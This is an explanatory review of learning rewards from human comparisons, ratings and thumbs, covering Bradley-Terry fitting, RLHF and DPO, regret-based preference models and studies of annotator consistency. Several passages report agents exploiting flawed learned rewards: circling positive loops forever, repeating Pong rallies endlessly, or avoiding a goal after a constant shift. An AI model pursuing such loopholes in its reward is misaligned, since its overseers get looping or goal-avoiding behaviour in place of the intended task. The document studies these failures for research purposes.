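In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of a choice are the exponential of the gap between the scores, so odds of two to one correspond to a gap of ln 2, or 0.69. If C's score is set to 0, B's is 0.69 and A's is 1.39. The loss is 3.82, compared with 4.16 if all three had the same score. The fit predicts that A would beat C four times out of five, although nobody compared the two.

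Now three people also compare A with C, and again only two choose A. No scores can match all three results, because odds of two to one for A over B and for B over C imply four to one for A over C. The best compromise is 0.47 for A, 0 for B and −0.47 for C. These scores predict 61 per cent for A over B, 61 per cent for B over C and 72 per cent for A over C, compared with 67 per cent in each of the three votes.

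Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove what such a compromise is in general. The fit comes as close as a Bradley-Terry model can to people's real choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If 300 people had compared A with C and split in the same proportion, the gap between those two would have shrunk to about 0.69, and the other gaps would have shrunk with it. The scores therefore depend on which pairs a designer shows people as well as on what people think of them. (Choices that run in a circle, with C preferred to A, fit worse still.)

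Unanimous votes cause a different problem. If everyone prefers A to B, widening the gap between the two scores always lowers the loss, so no finite gap is best. Christiano and colleagues penalise large weights in the network, which holds the scores down. Because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious, they also assume that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which keeps the predicted probability from exceeding 95 per cent.

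### What the votes leave open

Adding 100 to all three scores changes no gap, no probability and no loss. Comparisons can never settle this constant.

The scale is also open. A fuller version of the model divides each gap by a noise level T, which is high when people choose erratically:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)) / T))

Doubling both the scores and T gives the same probabilities. Designers usually set T to 1, so the scale of the rewards depends on how consistently people choose. If nine people in ten had preferred A to B, instead of two in three, the gap would have been 2.20 instead of 0.69. We cannot tell from the votes whether that larger gap would mean that A is much better or that people were paying closer attention.

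Neither piece of missing information matters when an agent only has to find the best of several attempts at one task, because A still ranks first after any shift or any stretch by a positive factor. The missing information does matter in three common situations.

The first is a comparison across contexts. People who judge a chatbot usually see two answers to the same prompt, so their votes don't determine how scores for one prompt compare with scores for another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions predict the same choices and have the same best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. A score of 3 for a poem and 1 for a recipe is therefore no evidence that the poem is better, and the votes give a developer no basis for discarding every answer that scores below 2.

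The scale of the learned reward matters when a designer adds it to another reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual weighted sum of a task reward and an exploration bonus. A weight that works with careful annotators may be too large or too small with careless ones, because the learned reward is on a different scale.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step can also reverse the goal when attempts vary in length. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of an agent that loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding two points to every step turns −1 into +1, and the best policy becomes avoiding the goal for ever. If all clips have the same number of steps, both reward functions predict the same choices. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and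 colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study this kind of ambiguity in general and find that it can remain even with unlimited data.

Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing task endings that depended on the agent's behaviour, such as a robot falling over. They also shifted the learned rewards to an average of zero.

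### What the 2017 experiments found

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, hiding the real reward from the agent. Most of the people giving feedback were contractors, who were given a one- or two-sentence description of each task. They took three to five seconds per comparison, for a total of 30 minutes to five hours.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the real reward. When the task was to get a four-legged robot to move, human feedback worked better than artificial feedback computed from the real reward. The contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

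The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, most agents learned a good deal, but many did worse than agents trained on the game score. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent beat one trained on the score with the same algorithm. Each result with human feedback comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

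The more striking demonstrations had no programmed reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, so this result does not show that untrained people could do the same.

They also removed parts of the method one at a time, using artificial feedback. The most instructive failure came from collecting all the comparisons at the start. The reward model then covered only the kinds of behaviour the untrained agent had shown. In Pong, some agents learned not to lose points but never learned to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. New comparisons during training are therefore essential, because the agent keeps reaching situations the old ones did not cover.

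Another test replaced comparisons with the true total reward for each clip. On the robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that a network had trouble predicting them. In Atari, neither was consistently better. A program supplied both signals, so the test compares how easily a network learns from each and does not measure how reliably people give scores.

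Clips also worked much better than single frames. A longer clip gave more information per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening.

### The version for language models

With a language model, people compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips. Developers first fine-tune the model on good example answers. They then have it write pairs of answers, ask people to choose between them, and fit a reward model to those choices. The reward model is typically a copy of the language model whose final layer produces one number instead of a next-word prediction.

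Reinforcement learning then raises the predicted reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity to maximise on average is

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π is the policy in training, π_ref is the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If training raises an answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the penalty for giving that answer is β × ln 4, or 1.39β. The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those that people judged, and the penalty discourages the policy from giving other kinds of answers. The penalty also preserves some variety in the answers.

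The best policy under this objective has a simple form. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose A, B and C are now three answers, with the scores from the first six votes:

| Answer | Score | Starting probability | Best policy at β = 1 | Best policy at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.39 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
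| C | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Without the penalty, the best policy would give answer A every time. Adding a constant to all three scores still makes no difference, because it cancels in the rescaling. But the scale of the scores now matters even within one prompt, because doubling them has the same effect as halving β. If annotators agree more often, the policy will therefore move further from its starting point unless the developer adjusts β.

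### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this calculation also works backwards. Given the starting policy and the best policy, one can recover the scores:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on x

In the table at β = 1, training doubles the probability of A, leaves B unchanged and halves C. The logarithms of those ratios are 0.69, 0 and −0.69, which differ by the same amounts as the original scores. The extra term takes too much computation for a real language model because it involves a sum over all possible answers. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula, which makes the method possible.

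Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts these log-ratios into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of the scores and adjusts the language model to minimise it:

loss = − log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here y_w is the chosen answer, y_l is the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function. Each comparison raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly when the model's implicit scores rank the pair in the wrong order. The language model does not need to generate new answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO performed at least as well as the standard procedure on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to six billion parameters.

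DPO removes the reward model but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, so it still has a problem when people always prefer one answer, because the loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios grows. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reviews several successors to DPO. One of them, IPO, addresses this problem by training toward a fixed gap. Another, KTO, needs only "good" or "bad" labels for single answers.

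A more basic difference is that DPO normally learns from a fixed set of comparisons. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that such methods need data covering the answers of every policy training might produce, whereas reinforcement learning with fresh answers needs data covering only the best policy's answers. The endless rallies in Pong are an early example of what can happen when the comparisons no longer cover the policy's behaviour. Some developers therefore alternate rounds of DPO with collecting new comparisons of the current model's answers, which restores the original loop.

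### Comparisons beside checked answers

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) treat comparisons as the foundation of RLHF and list verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking an answer, among its extensions. They point out that politeness, tone, creativity and safety are hard to reduce to a single correct response. Comparisons remain most useful for these qualities, which a program can't score by checking an answer.

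Pukdee and colleagues count AI labelling systems, as well as people, among the sources of comparison data. Comparisons are also used to evaluate finished models. Public "arenas" ask users to choose between two anonymous answers, then rank the models using much the same statistics as those used to learn a reward.

### What does a comparison of two clips measure?

So far, a clip's score has been the sum of the rewards inside it, which researchers call its *partial return*. This assumes that people judge only what happens during the clip. Knox and colleagues argued in 2022 that they usually don't.

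Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the goal is five steps away. In one clip the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split, but nearly anyone would choose the first. In another of their examples, a car speeds towards a wall in one clip and escapes a crash with a scrape in the other. Only the scrape has incurred a penalty so far, so the standard model predicts a preference for the clip in which the car is about to crash.

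Knox and colleagues propose that people judge *regret*, the distance from the best possible play. In a task without chance events,

regret = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)]

where V* is the return that a perfect agent would get from that state onwards. In the example, V* at the start is −5. After two steps towards the goal it is −3, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. After two steps away it is −7, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The Bradley-Terry formula stays the same, with negative regret as the score.

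When outcomes depend partly on chance, regret is defined to exclude luck. It is the sum of −A*(s, a) over the steps, where A* is the advantage of an action measured against the optimal policy. Buying a winning lottery ticket gives a high partial return, but it was still a bad decision. COACH also treats human feedback as an advantage, but measures it against the agent's current policy.

To test the idea, Knox and colleagues had online workers compare clips of a delivery van on a grid of 100 cells. The van gained 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and took a small penalty for each move. Before comparing clips, the workers learned these values as sums of money and practised driving the van. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

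The regret model predicted the choices better than partial return did, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62. Coin tosses would score 0.69. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people also tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more. This is good evidence that people look beyond the rewards inside a clip. But regret leaves most of the variation unexplained, since its loss corresponds to a probability of about 57 per cent for the choices people made, against 54 per cent for partial return.

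With about 90 choices or fewer, the regret model led to near-perfect driving more often than the partial return model did. With several hundred, both models led to near-perfect driving. However, the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to improve the partial return model, and without that batch it led to driving worse than random moves.

### When the algorithm assumes the wrong model

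Most algorithms assume partial return, so if Knox and colleagues are right, most fit the wrong preference model to their data. In that case, according to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), the network learns an estimate of the optimal advantage, A*, and the agent adds it up as though it were reward.

If the estimate were exact, this would do no harm. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero and all others have negative advantages, so the highest possible total is zero, and an agent gets it only by always choosing a best action. Learning would also be faster, because every mistake would bring an immediate negative reward. This may explain why the standard method works so well despite a doubtful assumption.

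Real estimates have errors, and the undetermined constant makes them worse. If the estimated advantages around some loop add up to slightly more than zero, the agent gets the most reward by circling forever, as in the "positive circuits" that praise creates. If every loop has a negative total, the agent ends the task as soon as it can, even when it should continue. In simulations on small grids, Knox and colleagues compared this mistaken use of the estimate as a reward with choosing the action that has the highest estimated advantage. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those. Adding clips that continue past the end of the task, with zero reward for each extra step, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

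Choosing the action with the highest estimated advantage needs no planning and no discount factor, much like TAMER's choice of the action with the highest predicted score. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) replaces the advantage with the log-probability that the policy gives to the action, so the policy can learn from comparisons by supervised learning alone, as in DPO, but for tasks with many steps.

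The dispute matters less for chatbots, because each comparison treats the whole answer as a single action. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) note in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that this largely removes the difference between the preference models. The difference could return as developers train language models on long conversations and tasks with many steps.

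Regret also has critics, because it assumes people judge an action by what a perfect agent would do next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road has the lower regret, but a car that steers imperfectly may go over the edge, and a person who assumes perfect driving will teach it to take that risk. In their experiment, changing participants' beliefs about the agent's ability changed their choices. This agrees with the dog-training study, in which people scored the same step differently depending on how good they thought the dog was.

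Researchers have not settled on a replacement. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats partial return and regret as the two mainstream models. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a third model that falls between them. It assumes that people understand where the agent's current policy leads but not what an optimal policy would do.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest influencing people to choose the way the preference model assumes, instead of changing the model. When they taught participants to judge by partial return or by regret, the participants' choices closely followed the rule they were taught. Changing only the wording of the question also helped, but the effect was significant only for some models and settings. When participants had to apply a rule to a new task, the training failed for one of the models, possibly because it had tired the participants.

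## Should people give thumbs, ratings or comparisons, and how consistent are they?

Data can be improved by training people to judge in a particular way or by changing the form of their answers. A thumbs up or down is quick to give and hard to misread. A rating also records how good or bad a move was, while with a comparison the teacher doesn't have to keep a fixed standard in mind.

An answer to a question with n possible answers can carry at most log₂ n bits of information, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. The limit is therefore 1 bit for a thumb and about 3.5 bits for a rating from 0 to 10. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* that a choice between two clips also carries at most 1 bit. This limit rises to about 1.6 bits if the person may also answer "about equal".

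Answers carry these maximum amounts of information only if people use every value equally often and never make mistakes. A teacher who praises nine moves in ten gives less than half a bit of information per thumb, even if every thumb is correct. Teachers also use rating scales differently, so one may give a 7 as praise and another as criticism.

### The same hundred clips, judged twice

Yu and colleagues measured how often people contradict themselves. They recorded six attempts at the button-pressing task, three successful and three failed, and cut them into 100 three-second clips, each containing one action. Ninety online workers judged all 100 clips, then judged them again without being told that the clips were repeated. Three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand did not notice the repetition.

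Workers who gave thumbs repeated their own verdict on 76.3 per cent of clips on average, while workers who gave ratings repeated the exact number only 25.2 per cent of the time. Agreement for ratings rises to 58.2 per cent if a difference of one point is allowed, and to 77.7 per cent if two points are allowed. The last figure does not differ significantly from the one for thumbs. Yu and colleagues conclude that the gap in consistency disappears when small mismatches are tolerated.

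However, a wider tolerance also makes chance agreement more likely. Suppose a worker's two answers to a clip were unrelated. Two thumbs answers would still agree half the time if the worker gave thumbs up and thumbs down equally often. If the worker used all eleven ratings equally often, two ratings would match exactly in 11 of the 121 possible pairs, fall within one point of each other in 31, and within two points in 49.

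Real people use scales less evenly. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues had 36 people score a robot from 1 to 10, and on average each person used 7.33 of the ten numbers. The table therefore includes an uneven case in which 70 per cent of thumbs are positive and each worker uses only seven neighbouring ratings, all equally often. The corrected figure is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

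| Answer and tolerance | Observed agreement | Chance, even use | Corrected | Chance, uneven use | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs | 76.3% | 50.0% | 0.53 | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Ratings, exact match | 25.2% | 9.1% | 0.18 | 14.3% | 0.13 |
| Ratings, within one point | 58.2% | 25.6% | 0.44 | 38.8% | 0.32 |
| Ratings, within two points | 77.7% | 40.5% | 0.63 | 59.2% | 0.45 |

If ratings within two points of each other count as agreement, ratings look more consistent than thumbs when workers use the scale evenly, and equally consistent when they use it unevenly. But if workers had kept to five neighbouring ratings, chance alone would produce 76 per cent agreement, and the observed 77.7 per cent would be almost no evidence of consistency. The conclusion that ratings are as consistent as thumbs therefore holds only if people spread their ratings fairly widely.

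Counting ratings within two points of each other as the same also removes most of the extra detail that justified the longer scale. Each rating becomes equivalent to four others, and an 11-point scale contains only two separate groups of five.

The thumbs were also noisy. Suppose that each clip has a verdict the worker would settle on after long thought, and that each thumb matches it with probability c, independently of the other thumb. Two thumbs agree when both match or both miss, so c² + (1 − c)² = 0.763, and c is about 0.86. A thumb then carries at most about 0.42 bits, when good and bad clips are equally common. For an algorithm such as Advise, which requires an estimate of the teacher's reliability, 0.86 would be an upper limit, because a worker who misunderstands the task the same way twice gives matching thumbs that are both wrong.

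Yu and colleagues also compared the feedback with the quantities it is assumed to measure in TAMER, policy shaping and COACH. They found no significant difference between thumbs and ratings for any of the three, although a modest difference could easily go undetected with groups of 45. The whole study took only slightly longer with ratings, averaging 29 minutes and 56 seconds, compared with 29 minutes and 22 seconds with thumbs.

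### STEADY: turning ratings into weighted thumbs

If the trouble with ratings is partly that people place "good" at different points on the scale, a program can try to find each person's dividing line. Yu and colleagues' filter, STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics), does this while the ratings arrive:

1. It splits the teacher's first 20 ratings at their average into a positive and a negative group.
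2. It tries each new rating in both groups and keeps it in the one that leaves the groups further apart. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that the ratings in one group would have to move along the scale to match the other group.
3. It weights the rating by its position. A rating that lies beyond its own group's mean, away from the other group, gets a weight above 1. A rating on the side facing the other group counts for less.
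4. If the rating lies within three standard deviations of both means, the groups overlap too much. The filter then moves the lowest positive rating into the negative group and the highest negative rating into the positive one, unless the new rating is itself that extreme value.
5. It multiplies the weight by +1 or −1 and passes the result to the learning algorithm.

Suppose a strict teacher has given 2, 3 and 4 to bad moves and 7, 8 and 9 to good ones. As long as no positive rating is lower than a negative one, the Wasserstein distance between the two groups is the difference between their means. A new 7 would leave the groups 4.75 apart if it joined the positive ratings and 4 apart if it joined the negative ones, so it counts as praise. Now suppose a generous teacher has given 6, 7 and 7 to bad moves and 9, 10 and 10 to good ones. A new 7 would leave these groups 2.33 apart if it joined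 the positive ratings and 2.92 apart if it joined the negative ones, so it counts as criticism.

To test the filter, Yu and colleagues trained a separate TAMER agent on each worker's recorded feedback and ran every agent ten times on the real arm. The return could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained on filtered ratings scored 4.22 points higher on average than agents trained on thumbs, and 5.12 points higher than agents trained on raw ratings. Simpler ways of converting the ratings did worse than STEADY. Agents scored 4.99 points lower when every rating above five counted as positive, and 6.07 points lower when each rating was compared with the average of recent ones.

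These differences imply that thumbs beat unfiltered ratings by about 0.9 points, so a longer scale alone was not enough. STEADY changes both the dividing line and the weights, and the experiment does not separate their effects. Yu and colleagues also tested the filter on the same recordings they had studied before designing it, and the teachers never saw a robot respond to their feedback. The gain is promising, but it needs repeating with new teachers and a robot that learns as they watch.

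### Classes, episode scores and sliders

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build each person's own rating scale into the reward model. A person watches a single clip and puts it in a class, such as bad, neutral or good. The model adds up its predicted rewards over each clip and rescales the totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. It then sets the boundaries between classes so that each class holds as many clips as the person put in it. If the person called 40 per cent of the clips bad, the boundary between bad and neutral goes just above the lowest 40 per cent of totals.

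For a clip with the rescaled total R, the probability of class i, which lies between the boundaries R_i and R_{i+1}, is proportional to

exp(−k (R − R_i)(R − R_{i+1}))

where a larger k describes a more consistent person. With two classes, a boundary at 0.4 and k = 10, a clip with a total of 0.3 has a 73 per cent chance of the label "bad". A more generous person has a lower boundary, so the same clip can count as good without any change in its predicted reward.

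White and colleagues had 20 people without experience of the tasks train simulated robots for 30 minutes with each of two methods, in random order. With one method they sorted clips into two classes, in effect giving a thumbs up or down, and with the other they compared clips. The participants classified 14.03 clips a minute but made only 8.7 comparisons a minute. They found comparisons more demanding and more discouraging, although they liked the two methods equally. On the two tasks with a measurable reward, agents trained with classes did about as well as those trained with comparisons, or better.

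There is less evidence on longer scales. One of the researchers labelled clips of a simulated cheetah using between two and eight classes, with three training runs for each number of classes. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. When a program supplied the labels, more classes improved results for a two-legged walker but worsened them for a four-legged robot. White and colleagues suspect that evenly spaced boundaries between classes were a poor fit for the four-legged robot.

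Scores can also be converted into comparisons, as in Pref-GUIDE. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) asks for a score from 0 to 10 for a whole episode, then treats every pair of scored episodes as a comparison. This turns 300 scores into 44,850 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because one careless score affects 299 of them.

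To limit the damage, Liu and colleagues trust a pair less when its scores are close. If two scores differ by d points, the reward model's target probability for the higher-scoring episode is

1 − 1 / (2(d + 2)²)

which is 0.94 for a one-point difference and 0.99 for a four-point difference. The first figure looks overconfident. Yu and colleagues' workers moved their rating of an identical clip by exactly one point about a third of the time. Whole episodes may be easier to judge consistently, and Liu and colleagues' interface helps by showing four earlier episodes with their scores. Teachers can revise those scores or skip an episode they find difficult.

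In most of Liu and colleagues' tests, a program acted as the teacher. Their method matched or beat PEBBLE, an algorithm that learns from comparisons, even though PEBBLE received more than three times as many labels. This advantage in labels mostly disappears when measured by how much a teacher would have to watch. A scored episode usually lasted 300 steps, while a comparison used two 50-step clips, so three comparisons require about as much viewing as one score. In the only test with real people, a handful of users gave about 300 scores to teach a simulated arm to press a button. Liu and colleagues did not measure how tiring this was.

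A slider between two options combines a comparison with a rating. In Wilde and colleagues' study, people watched two ways a robot could serve a drink and moved a slider towards the one they preferred, further if the preference was stronger. The slider ran from −1 to +1 in steps of 0.1. In their model, the slider's position is proportional to the difference in reward until the difference is so large that the person pushes the slider to the end. This threshold varies between people, so the algorithm estimates it along with the rewards.

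Two experiments, with 18 and 14 participants, compared sliders with a choice that included "about equal". Each participant answered ten questions per method. Rewards learned from sliders better predicted the participants' answers to new questions, but the main test of this used slider questions. Participants who saw the path the robot had learned did not rate it significantly higher with either format. Participants found the slider slightly but consistently harder to use, and no more expressive.

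How the robot chose its questions made more difference. Its predictions were better when it picked pairs whose answers would reveal most about the person's preferences than when it picked pairs at random. Participants also tended to prefer the resulting paths, though that difference was only borderline statistically significant. For a short session, then, a designer may gain more from better questions than from a finer scale.

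Thumbs or a few classes are a sensible default when the teacher has little time. Longer scales are worth trying when one person gives enough ratings for a program to learn how that person uses the scale. Comparisons are better suited to small differences because they can rank two good clips that would fall in the same class, but they can't show that both clips are bad. White and colleagues therefore suggest using classes first to find reasonable behaviour and comparisons later to refine it.

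### Agreement about language-model answers

OpenAI reported that the annotators who compared answers for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Yu and colleagues' figure for robot clips, 76.3 per cent, is how often people agreed with themselves. The similar figures do not show that robot clips and written answers are equally hard to judge, because two annotators can each be perfectly consistent and still disagree if they want different things.

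Ratings and choices can also conflict for the same text. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both for the same model outputs and found that the preference implied by the ratings differed from the direct choice about 60 per cent of the time, for human and AI annotators alike. Ties may explain part of this, because equal ratings imply no preference even when a person asked to choose would pick one answer. Even so, a developer who replaces comparisons with ratings to save money may reward different answers.

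### Prompted and volunteered thumbs

Besides the format, a designer has to decide whether the program should prompt the teacher for feedback at regular intervals or let the teacher choose when to give it. Coroiu and colleagues compared the two in virtual reality. Participants sorted crates in a workshop while a humanoid robot carried crates to and from them, crossing the paths of two other robots. Each time, participants gave a thumbs up or down on whether the robot had kept "sufficient distance to other actors". For 21 participants, the question appeared after every third crate that the robot took to the conveyor belt. The other 23 opened it whenever they wished.

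People gave more thumbs when prompted, an average of 9.22 each compared with 5.24 when volunteering, without a credible increase in mental workload. But 93 per cent of the prompted thumbs were positive, compared with 78 per cent of the volunteered ones, so people gave an average of about 0.6 negative thumbs each when prompted and 1.2 when volunteering. A thumb carries little information when almost all thumbs are positive. At these rates, a prompted thumb can carry at most 0.37 bits and a volunteered one 0.76, so the volunteered thumbs can carry more information in total, despite being fewer.

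The volunteered thumbs also tracked how safe people felt, measured by a questionnaire after the session, better than the prompted ones did. The estimated difference was 1.0 in the statistical model's units (95 per cent credible interval 0.13 to 1.9). Volunteered thumbs may also have responded more to how close the robot had come to hitting the person, but the evidence was weaker (interval −0.01 to 0.35). Coroiu and colleagues suggest that prompted people judge the last few seconds, in which nothing may have gone wrong, while volunteers react to an incident as it happens.

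The design of the prompts may partly explain the result. They appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, which could have encouraged a favourable answer. The wording was also a problem, because the robots stopped automatically within a metre of anyone, so the distance was always "sufficient" to avoid a collision. Prompting people at random moments, or asking about comfort, might have worked better.

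Coroiu and colleagues also excluded four people who gave no feedback, so the averages leave out the main risk of relying on volunteers, which is that they may stay silent. All the participants worked at the researchers' institute. The robot followed standard navigation software and learned nothing, so the experiment shows that volunteered thumbs describe people's feelings better, but not that they would train a safer robot.

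### Different teachers and moving standards

The people described so far differed in how they used the scale, which a filter can correct. Georgiou and colleagues found that people also differed in what they were scoring. Their participants scored a robot as it played Set, a game in which the player looks for three cards that are all alike or all different on each of four features. A wrong pick can be close because it includes one or two cards from the correct solution or because it satisfies the rule on some of the features, and nobody told the participants how to weigh these.

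Nearly everyone gave correct picks full or almost full marks, but people scored wrong picks differently. Georgiou and colleagues fitted a simple formula to each person's scores. Only the number of correct cards significantly affected the scores of nine people, only the number of satisfied features affected those of seven, and both affected those of twenty. On average, the formulas explained 84 per cent of the variation in a person's scores, so people applied fairly steady criteria.

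The researchers then used each formula to score picks on ten million boards of eight cards, and trained a neural network on the scores. The networks found the solution on between 3.2 and 100 per cent of new boards, averaging 62.9 per cent. Random guessing would succeed about 1.8 per cent of the time, so the network trained on the worst teacher's formula learned almost nothing. A plausible reason is that counting satisfied features requires looking only at the three chosen cards, whereas knowing which cards belong to the solution requires solving the whole board. Knowing about machine learning or having played Set before did not significantly help.

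The formulas removed each person's random errors, so inconsistency cannot explain these failures. But the formulas were simplifications, and no network learned from the people's actual scores. The result still suggests that teachers should not be chosen by consistency alone. Rescaling the scores would not fix a criterion that is hard for the algorithm to learn.

Yu and colleagues' workers also differed from one another. On average, the feedback of a worker who gave thumbs differed significantly from that of 58.1 per cent of the others, compared with 84.4 per cent for ratings. The test compares how often people use each value, not how they order the clips, so two people who rank every clip identically can count as different because one is more generous. These figures therefore reflect differences in how people use the scale more than differences of opinion.

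Individual workers' feedback also changed over time. Between the first and second rounds, the pattern of feedback changed significantly for 15 of the 45 workers who gave thumbs and 27 of the 45 who gave ratings. More than half of all workers became more generous. Both rounds showed the same clips, so, unlike in the dog-training study, the robot's behaviour cannot explain the change.

A robot's behavior can change how people teach it, even when it is not learning. In *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some, a scripted robot used gaze and movement to appear responsive. People concluded that it was learning, and exaggerated their demonstrations or changed their timing to help it. A designer who adds nods and glances to keep teachers engaged may also change the feedback they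 give.

Comparisons ought to drift less, since the person applies one standard to both clips at the same moment. Yu and colleagues did not test this. An experiment in which the same people repeated comparisons, thumbs and ratings on the same clips would show whether comparisons do drift less.

### Can teachers tell whether their feedback helped?

Teachers adjust their feedback to the progress they think the agent is making, so it matters whether they judge that progress correctly. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested this with 280 people, who taught an agent to collect coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, a participant watched the agent, marked its wrong moves and supplied better ones. The program then picked the policy that agreed most with those corrections from a ready-made set.

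In a group that had to accept every policy update, only 65 per cent of updates improved the agent's average score over 18 boards, while 74 per cent improved its score on the board where the person had given the corrections. Some updates therefore improved the agent on that board but made it worse on others.

Other participants watched the old and new policies side by side and decided which to keep. When they saw both on the board they had just corrected, they chose correctly for only 42.0 per cent of the updates that had made the agent worse overall. That is below the 50 per cent expected by chance, even though the researchers had warned them that updates could do harm. When they saw both on the board where the two policies' scores differed most, they chose correctly 72.7 per cent of the time.

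People rated the familiar board higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent, but the other demonstration was more helpful. A teacher's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that training is working.

Solomon and colleagues' remedy uses the task's true scoring rule to find the most revealing board, but a designer doesn't have that rule when human feedback is the only source of reward. The designer could instead look for situations in which the two policies act differently, but wouldn't know in advance which differences matter. The participants also gave corrections rather than thumbs or ratings. People might find it even harder to trace the effects of thumbs or ratings, which give less explicit guidance about what to change.

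### Simulated teachers

Researchers often replace the human teacher with a program that knows the true reward, because it gives feedback instantly and without fatigue. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, compared such a program's labels with human ones. Their method teaches an agent a range of behaviours, and the labeller puts each clip in a category, such as running or jumping, or marks it as irrelevant. In a navigation task with four target regions, the researchers themselves gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes. The program's labels differed from theirs in 30 per cent of cases.

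Some of this was random variation on both sides. Hussonnois and colleagues think a mismatch in criteria mattered more, because the program rejected paths that ended just outside a target region while people often accepted them. Unlike random errors, this difference does not tend to cancel out over many labels, so an agent trained by people will learn a slightly larger region. The behaviours learned from the two sets of labels nevertheless looked similar. The 30 per cent comes from experts sorting clips into categories, so it is not an error rate for ordinary users giving thumbs.

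Simulated teachers also tend to be more consistent than people. Wilde and colleagues gave their simulated users' slider positions random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, but chose 0.35 for real users after pilot trials. In the noisier of Liu and colleagues' two simulations, a teacher who scored the same episode twice would give scores within two points of each other about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 77.7 per cent for Yu and colleagues' human workers.

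A simulation can still show that an algorithm fails under a known kind of error. Hussonnois and colleagues found that the harm was limited when 10 per cent of labels were wrong, but that the behaviours were badly damaged, before any further training, when more than half were wrong. But simulations are a poor guide to choosing between feedback formats, because they don't capture the extra effort a person needs to use a slider rather than a thumbs up or down, and a simulated rater's scale shifts only if someone programs it to.

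### From robots to language models

The findings about private scales and drift should also apply to language models, since neither depends on a robot. A filter like STEADY could get enough data to learn the scale of a paid annotator who rates hundreds of answers, but not that of a chatbot user who leaves three thumbs a month. Agreement rates need to be corrected for chance in both fields, and Georgiou and colleagues' finding that consistent criteria can still be hard to learn from applies to both as well.

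The measurements of time and effort are less likely to transfer to long written answers. White and colleagues' participants watched clips lasting a second or two, and comparing them meant watching two clips instead of one. With long written answers, most of the work may be reading the prompt and checking facts, and some of that work can be done once for both answers. Depending on the task, a comparison might take much less time and effort than two ratings, or much more than one thumb.

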